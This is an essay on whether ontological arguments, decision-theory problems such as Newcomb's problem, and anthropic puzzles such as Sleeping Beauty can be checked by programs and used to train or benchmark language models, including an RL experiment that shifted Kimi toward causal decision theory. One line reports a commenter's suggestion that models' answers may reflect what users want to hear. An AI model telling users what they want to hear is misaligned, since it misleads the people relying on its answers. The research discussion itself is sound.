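Some defenders of ontological arguments don't think it is a fault for a premise to be equivalent to the conclusion. *Does the ontological argument beg the question*, from the Christian apologetics organisation Reasonable Faith, discusses a different version, which starts from the premise that it is possible that God necessarily exists. It argues that the equivalence shows only that the argument is valid. Someone can believe the premise first and then discover what it implies.

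Equivalence shows more than validity, since a valid argument only needs the premises to imply the conclusion. But the point about belief is a good one. A number is divisible by 9 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 4,518 add up to 18, so 4,518 is divisible by 9, and nobody would call that reasoning circular. The digit sum is useful because we can work it out without already knowing the answer. Whether Anselm's premise is useful in this way depends on whether anyone has a reason to accept it other than believing that God exists.

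### True and trivial

Kim's entry includes a theorem called "Contingency_Preserved", which is described in a comment as a guarantee that contingency is preserved. The theorem is that either the Trinity implies a certain truth about the created world or it doesn't. This is true of any two statements, and the proof doesn't use the theorem's one assumption.

Kim's "God exists" is trivial for a less obvious reason. Kim defines both "God exists" and "God exists in the world" as the claim that a maximal ground exists. A maximal ground is a proposition that no other relevant proposition exceeds in support and that has at least as many links as any other maximal candidate. The main file has no links, because a link needs three different propositions and there are only two, true and false. Only the support requirement remains, and at least one of the two truth values always meets it, because they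 can't each rank below the other. A maximal ground therefore always exists, so Kim's theorem doesn't need its assumption that one does.

The third chapter of Anselm's *Proslogion* contains another argument, which philosophers usually formalise with modal logic. In *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*, Rushby (2020) finds that the published versions he examined are all essentially similar, and that the argument is trivial given the modal axioms.

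The version of the ontological argument that Reasonable Faith defends relies on the S5 rule that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. If it is possible that God necessarily exists, then God necessarily exists. But by the same rule, if it is possible that there is necessarily no God, then there is necessarily no God. The logic supports both inferences equally, so the dispute is entirely about which possibility to accept.

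A program can catch some trivial theorems, including both of Kim's, by trying to prove the conclusion without any premises. It can also check whether the proof still works without the definition of a key term. Rushby, in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, shows that all the formalisations he examines lead to variants in which "than which there is no greater" has no particular meaning. These variants are open to the objection, made by Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo, that similar reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island.

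Proof length is a poor measure of triviality. The proof that Spinoza's substances can't share all their attributes took only six lines, but it clarified a real dispute. Rewarding longer proofs would also encourage models to add pointless steps.

### Why begging the question resists a formal test

A program can search for a minimal set of premises by removing one at a time and using a prover and a model finder to test whether it was needed. Benzmüller arrived at the argument in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* through this kind of experimentation.

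But the argument "God exists, therefore God exists" passes all of these checks. Its premise is consistent and it adds no axioms. Without the premise, a world without God is a countermodel.

Rushby's *Mechanically Assisted Examination of Begging the Question in Anselm's Ontological Argument* describes begging the question as assuming what one is trying to prove. One obvious test is whether the conclusion, together with any other premises, implies the suspect premise. This test catches "God exists, therefore God exists" and the one-premise version of Anselm's argument.

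The test also flags this argument as circular: it is raining; if it is raining, the streets are wet; so the streets are wet. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its second half is true, so the conclusion that the streets are wet implies the second premise. The test would flag every argument of this form, including many that nobody considers circular.

The test is also easy to evade. An argument from "God exists and grass is green" to "God exists" passes, because the conclusion doesn't imply that grass is green. Having the program find the weakest premise that would still support the conclusion doesn't help, because for any argument with a single premise, that is the conclusion itself, so every such argument would look circular.

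Rushby proposes three related criteria for begging the question and finds that at least one of them applies to every formalisation of Anselm's argument he examines. Silvestre and Béziau (2018), in *Formal Approaches to the Ontological Argument*, report this as showing that all the formalisations beg the question in some way. That may be right, but the criteria could also be too broad.

Refining the test can't solve the whole problem, because an argument begs the question when people have no reason to accept the premise apart from the conclusion. Two people can put forward the same formulas, one with an independent reason for the premise and one without, and a program that checks only the formulas can't distinguish the two cases.

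It could require the reason and check that too. Blumson formalises an argument by the philosopher Ted Parent for Anselm's remaining premise. The argument assumes that something exists in reality, that God is conceivable, and that if exactly one of two things exists and one of them is God, then God is the one that exists. Isabelle confirms that Anselm's premise follows, provided that "conceivable" applies only to descriptions that something fits. Parent himself doubts this restriction, because we seem able to conceive of the largest positive integer, though no such number exists.

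## Decision theory: checkable calculations and disputed theories

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when the results are uncertain. Its rival theories are rules for calculating which act to choose, so a program can apply each rule and mark a model's answer right or wrong. Philosophers mostly agree on the calculations but have argued for over fifty years about which rule is correct.

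### Newcomb's problem

The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You are presented with a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left it empty if it expected you to two-box. Its predictions are correct for 99% of people who one-box and 99% of people who two-box.

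Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Taking only the opaque box would be strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT values the two acts as follows:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the box. If p is the probability you give to the million being there before you choose, the values are:

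- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is, so CDT recommends it.

The two theories differ only in the probabilities they use. Let s range over the possible states of the world that the act can't affect, such as whether the million is in the box, and let u(a, s) be how good act a turns out in state s:

- EDT's value for a = Σ P(s given a) × u(a, s)
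- CDT's value for a = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

A program can produce thousands of such problems by changing the amounts and the predictor's accuracy. It can also generate questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as how accurate the predictor must be before EDT recommends one-boxing. If the accuracy is r, EDT recommends one-boxing when r × 1,000,000 is more than (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so r must be above 50.05%.

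None of this determines which theory is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the two groups were offered different amounts, and that everyone who took both boxes got all the money available to them. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise you to take both, whatever was inside. The post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which two-boxing was the most popular answer, with only about 39% support.

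The smoking lesion case seems to count against EDT. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to advise against it, although abstaining can't prevent the cancer. Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. Someone who has noticed the desire learns nothing more about the lesion from deciding to smoke, so EDT permits smoking.

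Proofs about decision theories can depend on the same dispute. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes a decision theory and shows that, under certain assumptions, it performs best by a measure based on imposing one theory on a whole population. A program could check a proof like this, but the result will only persuade people who accept that measure, and two-boxers have long denied that getting richer shows that a choice was rational.

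### When the question leaves something out

Even "What does EDT recommend?" has a checkable answer only if the problem includes the necessary probabilities. Suppose we knew only that the predictor is right 99% of the time overall. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor could reach that accuracy by always predicting one-boxing. Everyone would then find the million, two-boxers would leave with $1,001,000, and EDT would recommend two-boxing.

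The same problem arises when a model plays against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting is one point better whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. But if the other player is a copy who will probably make the same choice, cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so EDT may recommend cooperating.

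In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with consistent cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

The models didn't all interpret the score in the same way. Those that treated 60% as the chance of both players making the same choice still had to decide what the other player would do the rest of the time. Most often they assumed it would defect, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the payoffs above, these assumptions lead to different recommendations:

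| If the players don't match, the other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | 0 | cooperating |
| does the opposite | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | defecting |

An answer key that listed only one of these recommendations would penalise some models for reading an ambiguous question differently, even if their calculations were correct.

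CDT can also fail to give a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) discusses a puzzle called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. If you are confident you will go to Aleppo, Death is probably there, so CDT recommends staying in Damascus. Once you decide to stay, it recommends Aleppo. A question about CDT's advice here must state how likely you think you are to choose each city, or specify a version of CDT that handles this instability.

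### What representation theorems prove

Under both EDT and CDT, people should maximise an expected value. The usual argument for doing so comes from representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they were maximising an expected value.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous of these theorems in the 1940s. It is about preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. There are four axioms:

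- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Independence:** p is at least as good as q exactly when a chance of p, and otherwise r, is at least as good as the same chance of q, and otherwise r.
- **Continuity:** if q is ranked between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

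The theorem is that, with finitely many outcomes, someone's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves both directions in Isabelle.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Paris to one in Rome, and Rome to a remote village. Give Paris a utility of 1 and the village 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between Paris and the village that they like exactly as much as Rome. If that gamble has a 70% chance of Paris, Rome has a utility of 0.7. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, gives utilities that represent the same preferences.

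The holiday example comes from *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which presents a Lean version of the theorem. The continuity axiom printed there is different. It applies whenever p is strictly better than r and q is ranked between them, even if q ties with one of them, and it requires some mixture that includes both p and r to be strictly better than q. If q is p itself, some mixture of p and the worse r must be better than p, which independence rules out. The printed axioms can therefore hold only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries, so the theorem doesn't apply to anyone who prefers Paris to the village.

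Requiring q to be strictly worse than p and strictly better than r would fix this. The continuity axiom in the Isabelle proof avoids the problem because Parsert and Kaliszyk allow the "mixture" to be p or r alone. Searching for a situation in which Li's axioms are all true would expose the mistake only if the search required at least one strict preference, because complete indifference satisfies the axioms.

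A related Lean project also shows why it matters which statement Lean has checked. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) studies when a ranking of options with several features can come from adding up a score for each feature. The paper describes its main result as a ranking that meets the other axioms but violates a condition called double cancellation. But its example ranks options by added scores, and simple algebra shows that every such ranking satisfies double cancellation. The Lean theorem it names is instead about whether the axioms guarantee a fine enough scale for measuring the scores.

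People can accept that a proof is correct and still reject one of its axioms. The economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known challenge to the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both choices. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. A program can verify this contradiction, but some philosophers respond by doubting independence rather than calling these people irrational.

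The theorem doesn't settle Newcomb's problem either. It covers how to rank lotteries whose probabilities are given, but EDT and CDT assign different lotteries to the same act. One-boxing is a 99% chance of a million under EDT, but under CDT it is a chance of p, the same as for two-boxing. People who follow either theory can satisfy all four axioms.

Other representation theorems don't take probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. His axioms imply, for example, that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome makes no difference to which act is better. He also assumes that people can rank acts nobody could perform, including one that produces the same outcome whatever happens. In Savage's formula, the probability of a state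 doesn't depend on the act, which matches CDT if the states are things the person can't affect.

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker started from preferences between propositions, including propositions like "I take one box". One of their axioms is that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" is ranked between them. In their theory, the value of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. When the proposition describes an act, this is EDT's formula. Choosing between Savage's framework and Jeffrey and Bolker's therefore raises much the same question as choosing between CDT and EDT.

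### A benchmark with and without an answer key

DTBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, separates calculations from opinions. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote its 537 questions, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. The questions concern problems like Newcomb's, in which a choice provides evidence about what a predictor or a copy has done. Epoch AI, which publishes the results, explains that 407 questions test capability and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answers.

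A second specialist, Emery Cooper, independently checked the answers to the capability questions. The two experts only had to agree on what each decision theory implies in a given case, not on which theory is right. For questions with numbers, a program could repeat the check.

Cooper and colleagues include the capability questions in a combined index of conceptual reasoning. Random guessing would score 40% on these questions. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored the 98% mentioned earlier, making only about eight mistakes, so the best models can already do nearly all of these calculations.

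A model that answers these questions 98% correctly on average would learn little from them, because at least 85% of groups of eight answers to the same question would be unanimous and provide no training signal. A weaker model would have more to learn, but it would also earn rewards by guessing. Asking for a number, such as the accuracy at which EDT's recommendation changes, would make lucky guesses rarer.

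Kundu and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favourable to EDT. This could be evidence for EDT, but there are other explanations. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* suggests several reasons why models might favour one-boxing. Human raters may have rewarded it because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative, it may go along with whatever makes models score well in general, or it may be right. The attitude questions can't distinguish between these explanations, because they record only which answer a model gives.

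### Training Kimi against its own copies

A 2026 experiment showed that training can change a model's attitude to decision theories without using any questions about them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes how researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one, two stalls at a one-day fair sell the same goods, and each vendor must either hold the standard price or slash it. The model plays one vendor, and another instance of it with the same instructions plays the other. About half the versions used the payoffs given earlier, and the rest offered a lone defector 10 points instead of 2.

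For each version, Kimi wrote 16 responses. A program scored each response by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15. The training reinforced responses in proportion to how far they scored above the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation.

If 8 of the 16 responses cooperate, each cooperator faces 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) ÷ 15, or about −0.07. Each defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so it scores (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15, or about 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so the advantage is about +0.57 for each defector and −0.57 for each cooperator. The update makes defection more likely, even though every response would have scored 1 if all 16 had cooperated.

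The same thing happens in any group that contains both choices:

| Cooperators out of 16 | Score of each cooperator | Score of each defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A response that defects always scores about 1.13 more than one that cooperates in the same group. If every response cooperates, all the advantages are zero, so nothing reinforces cooperation. If one response defects, it scores 2 and training makes defection more likely. The group's average falls as more responses defect.

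We can also put this in terms of p, the model's probability of cooperating. Against a copy that cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2p. Defecting is always one point better, so the update lowers p. But the model's average score against its copies is

p × (2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p,

which is highest when the model always cooperates.

The update lowers the model's score because it compares each response with the others in its group while treating those others as fixed. CDT likewise treats a copy's choice as something you can't affect. Comparing a group of cooperators with a group of defectors would favour cooperation, but the update doesn't compare groups.

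Bell and colleagues had proved a related result for value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the learner takes one box. If it predicts one-boxing, taking one box gives a reward of 10 and taking both gives 15. If it predicts two-boxing, taking one box gives 0 and taking both gives 5. A learner that always takes one box therefore gets 10 each time, while one that always takes both gets 5. But whatever the learner usually does, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking one. A learner that keeps trying both actions will discover this, so it can't settle on one-boxing.

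Such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every action the learner takes is the best one given that it follows that policy. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. The theorem doesn't cover the update used on Kimi, which reinforces whole responses instead of estimating the value of each action, but the calculation above shows that this update also pushes toward ratifiable policies.

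### From defecting to endorsing CDT

The researchers tested whether a model trained to defect would also come to favour CDT in general. They asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it chose CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Overall, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched to CDT. Some of these answered abstract questions or questions about predictors, which the training hadn't included.

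Kimi could still work out what EDT and CDT recommend about as well as before, so a developer who tracked only its score on the capability questions would have missed the change.

Nobody had given Kimi an argument for CDT. At the start of training, its reasoning about the market stalls began with the point that slashing the price is better whatever the other vendor does, but went on to conclude that identical copies would choose alike, and Kimi held the price. By the end, the reasoning still included the fact that the other vendor was a copy, but concluded that Kimi's choice couldn't influence the copy's, and Kimi slashed the price. Training had reinforced arguments because they ended in defection, whether or not they were good.

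The new attitude also depended on how the researchers asked. Before training, Kimi never agreed that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma. Afterwards, it agreed 18 times out of 20. But many people on the internet forum LessWrong favour cooperating in such cases, and when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in them, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. So Kimi hadn't simply adopted CDT as a settled view. One commenter suggested that models' answers may partly reflect what they predict users want to hear.

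The researchers caution that they designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. AI companies are unlikely to train models on games so close to the prisoner's dilemma, and in ordinary training the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and less consistent. Later training might also easily reverse the effect. But companies may do far more training with several interacting models than this experiment involved.

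### Was defection a mistake?

The training may not have taught Kimi the wrong answer, even though its average score fell. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every system that uses the same decision procedure, so FDT usually recommends cooperating with a copy. But a commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that even FDT should probably recommend defection in this set-up.

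The way the training used the scores supports the objection. A response was reinforced only if it beat its group's average. If all 16 responses cooperated or all 16 defected, every advantage was zero. If some cooperated and others defected, only the defectors had positive advantages. A model that cared only about being reinforced would therefore have no reason to cooperate, even if it knew its copies would usually choose as it did. However, the points were explained in the prompts and this comparison was not, and a model that cared about the points would do best if all its copies cooperated.

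EDT may also recommend defecting, depending on what the model believes about itself. If Kimi knew its exact probability of cooperating, it would learn nothing new about its copy from its own choice, and EDT would recommend defecting, as CDT does. If it instead thought every probability from 0% to 100% was equally likely, cooperating would raise its estimate of the chance that the copy cooperates to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. With the original payoffs, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, and defecting has one of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. If the copy is equally likely to match either choice, EDT recommends cooperating only when the chance of a match is above 75%.

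The training rewarded defection, which several theories can support, so Kimi could have learned to defect without changing its position on EDT. Yet it moved towards CDT. The commenter who defended defection suggested that this may be because CDT provides a more straightforward argument for defecting.

Some commenters saw the falling average as a sign that the training algorithm was badly flawed. Others replied that standard reinforcement learning improves a model against fixed opponents, and that the trained Kimi would outscore the original against the same opponent. Developers who want better joint results can reward the team's total instead. That total is 2 points if both players cooperate, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does, so this reward favours cooperation.

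Rewarding the players' combined points wouldn't necessarily make a model favour EDT, since a CDT follower who wanted to maximise that total would also cooperate. But if the prompts still told each player to maximise its own points, the model would learn to cooperate where CDT recommends defecting, and its attitudes might shift towards EDT or FDT. Developers might choose between individual and team rewards purely to improve task results, and so change which decision theory their model endorses without anyone arguing for it.

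Developers who want to train a model to do the calculations without favouring a theory could name the theory in every question. They could ask what EDT and CDT each recommend in the same case, and reward correct answers equally. Asking the attitude questions before and after training would still be worthwhile, because Kimi's answers changed even though none of its training questions mentioned a decision theory.

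## Sleeping Beauty, the Doomsday argument and other anthropic puzzles

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy is given, and people disagree about how to use it. In an anthropic puzzle, they disagree about the probabilities, because someone in the puzzle is unsure who, where or when she is. A program can compute the answer under any stated rule, but it can also reward one side of the dispute without its designer noticing.

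### Two answers to Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

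Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argues for 1/3. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. The argument has two premises:

- If she learned that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because they feel exactly the same to her. So the two tails possibilities are equally probable.
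- If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could toss the coin afterwards, and she would then be predicting a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. So the two Monday possibilities are equally probable.

All three possibilities are therefore equally probable, and heads gets 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, and only new evidence about the coin should change that. Waking up provides none, because she already knew that she would wake at least once.

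Lewis accepted Elga's first premise, so he gave each of the two tails possibilities 1/4. He also accepted conditionalisation, the usual rule for learning, which discards the possibilities that new information excludes and rescales the rest. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads therefore rises to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. This is odd, because the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet.

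Elga's answer is also odd because Beauty's probability for heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight, although she has learned nothing she didn't expect. Elga explains the drop by saying that the day now matters to her. Heads has a probability of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her overall probability is a weighted average of the two.

We might want Beauty's credence in heads to be 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday. Under conditionalisation, this requires her to give "tails and Tuesday" a probability of zero when she wakes, and so to be certain that it isn't Tuesday. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, find Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads on learning that it is Monday implausible, and conclude that conditionalisation sometimes fails when people lose track of where or when they are.

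Others question the premise that Elga and Lewis share. Suppose Beauty thinks that, if the coin landed tails, the probability that it is Monday is q. Elga's second premise then gives heads a probability of q ÷ (1 + q), which is 1/3 only if q is 1/2. If q is 0.9, it is about 0.47. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines views that allow this kind of bias. The main motive for these views is to deal with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, complete with false memories. If the universe contains far more of these than ordinary people with the same experiences, treating all the possibilities equally implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. Bias avoids that conclusion, but Dogramaci and colleagues find that it creates other problems, including for the principle that we should match our beliefs to known chances.

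### How a reward picks a side

A natural way to train a model to give good probabilities is to penalise its squared error. If the model gives heads a probability of p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the coin lands heads and p² when it lands tails. But Beauty answers twice when the coin lands tails, so the program needs a rule for handling the second error.

If it adds the errors over all her awakenings, the expected loss is

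(1/2)(1 − p)² + (1/2)(p² + p²) = (1/2)(1 − p)² + p²,

which is smallest at p = 1/3. If it averages the errors within each run of the experiment, the expected loss is

(1/2)(1 − p)² + (1/2)p²,

which is smallest at p = 1/2. Kierland and Monton compare the two answers under both methods:

| Beauty's answer | Expected loss, errors added | Expected loss, errors averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
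| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

The group-relative update magnifies these small differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half of a group answers 1/3 and the other half 1/2, and the program scores them by expected loss, the better-scoring answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however close the scores are. The model would therefore be trained to answer 1/3 if the program adds the errors, and 1/2 if it averages them.

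Switching to another strictly proper score doesn't help, because *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* extends the result to all of them. A score is strictly proper if people expect to do best on it only by reporting the probability they actually believe. Adding the errors counts each tails run twice, so the best answer is p = 1/3, as if the coin landed tails two-thirds of the time. Scores that aren't proper can give worse results. If the penalty is the plain difference between p and the truth, adding the errors makes p = 0 the best answer, which means calling heads impossible. Averaging them gives every answer the same expected loss, so the model learns nothing.

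Simulating the experiment involves the same choice. In 1,000 runs, we would expect about 500 heads and 500 tails, and so about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails. Heads is the right answer in about a third of the awakenings and half of the runs. A programmer who stores each awakening as a separate training example has chosen 1/3, and one who picks a random awakening from each run has chosen 1/2, though either could look like a minor detail of data handling.

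Kierland and Monton give a reason for each method. Someone who adds the errors might say Beauty should care about being accurate every time she has an opinion. Someone who averages them might say that she should care only about her present opinion, and that since she doesn't know which awakening this is, the average is her best estimate of its error. Kierland and Monton think both aims are permissible, and therefore that both answers are.

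They are less neutral about a variant in which God creates a duplicate of Beauty if the coin lands tails, instead of waking her twice. They think Beauty should then answer 1/2, because a person shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to improve someone else's. The formulas are the same in both cases, so no program could detect this difference from them.

### The Doomsday argument

The two answers draw on two general rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of actual observers you count yourself among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all possible observers.

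To apply SSA, we keep the prior probability of each hypothesis and divide it equally among the observers who would exist if it were true. To apply SIA, we first multiply each prior by the number of those observers and rescale the results to sum to 1, then divide them in the same way. If each of Beauty's awakenings counts as an observer, the probability of heads is 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA.

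The choice matters a great deal in the Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the two totals seem equally likely before you consider your own place in history. Around 100 billion people were born before you. Under SSA, the probability of having exactly your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely if the total is small:

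(1/2 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (1/2 × 1/200 trillion) = 1,000.

The odds are now 1,000 to 1 that humanity will end fairly soon, a probability of 99.9%. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) starts with a lower prior of 5% for the smaller total, and the argument still raises it to 98%. The exact birth rank makes no difference as long as it is possible under both hypotheses.

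Lewis's answer of 2/3 comes from the same reasoning on a small scale. Beauty learns that she is at the earliest position, Monday, which favours the hypothesis with fewer awakenings.

SIA cancels the effect. It first gives the larger total 1,000 times more weight, because that total contains 1,000 times more people. Learning your birth rank then divides this relative weight by 1,000, so the odds return to 1 to 1. The cancellation is exact for any two totals, since we multiply each prior by the number of people and then divide by the same number.

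Bostrom describes stranger results of SSA. Adam and Eve are the only people, and they know that having a child would lead to 20 billion people in total. Adam doesn't want to go hunting, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose the deer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. If Adam and Eve have a child, the chance that a random person would be one of the first two is 1 in 10 billion. If they don't, it is 1. Under SSA, Adam should therefore be about 99.9999% sure that the deer will come. Bostrom argues that this doesn't give Adam any power over deer, but it does give him an extraordinary reason not to go hunting.

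### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA avoids these results but has an implausible consequence of its own. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković retell a thought experiment in which physicists in 2100 have two remaining theories of the universe, which seem equally plausible. The first implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. Using SIA, a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely to be true.

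In the sequel, the physicists bet with the philosopher on another pair of theories, whose numbers of observers differ by the same factor. The experiment favours the theory with fewer observers, and the philosopher loses $10,000. The chance of a misleading result was only one in a million. But the philosopher started with odds of a trillion to one in favour of the other theory, and the result only reduces them to a million to one, so the philosopher happily accepts a second bet on a repeat of the experiment.

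Bostrom and Ćirković consider this close to a refutation of SIA. The physicist Ken Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally plausible beforehand, but suggests we might have reason to consider larger universes less likely. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no preference for small universes. The suggestion also doesn't help in the sequel, where the two universes are the same size and differ only in how densely observers populate them.

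Anyone who accepts Elga's argument but finds the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion absurd needs to explain why the two cases differ. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty a trillion times if the coin lands tails. Elga's two premises are as plausible as before, and they now imply that she should be a trillion times more confident of tails than of heads. One could follow Kierland and Monton in distinguishing many moments in one life from many different people, but that distinction would need defending.

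### What a program can check

If a question specifies the rule, the priors and the reference class, arithmetic gives the answer, and a program can generate any number of such questions. The arithmetic is easy to get slightly wrong. In a draft of their paper, Kierland and Monton say that if God makes 999 duplicates of Beauty when the coin lands tails, the reasoning behind 1/3 would give heads a probability of 1/1,000. The figure should be 1/1,001, because there is one possible Beauty on heads and 1,000 on tails.

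A program could also try to catch a model that changes rules between problems. A model that answers 1/3 to Sleeping Beauty and 99.9% to the Doomsday argument seems to have used SIA for the first and SSA for the second. But it might have used SSA for both. Suppose Beauty's reference class includes ten other people, who exist however the coin lands. If it lands heads, 1 of the 11 members is an awakening of Beauty's, and if it lands tails, 2 of the 12 are. The probability of heads is then

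(1/11) ÷ (1/11 + 2/12) = 6/17, or about 35%.

With a very large reference class, SSA gives almost exactly 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty and still supports the Doomsday argument. A program therefore can't fairly mark a model down for switching assumptions unless the model has stated its rule and its reference class.

Programs can also check whether a set of beliefs would lead someone to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (Abramowitz, 2025) repeats an example by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening, she accepts a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Adding a few cents to each prize makes the bets attractive to someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses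 $10 twice. She ends up about $5 poorer either way.

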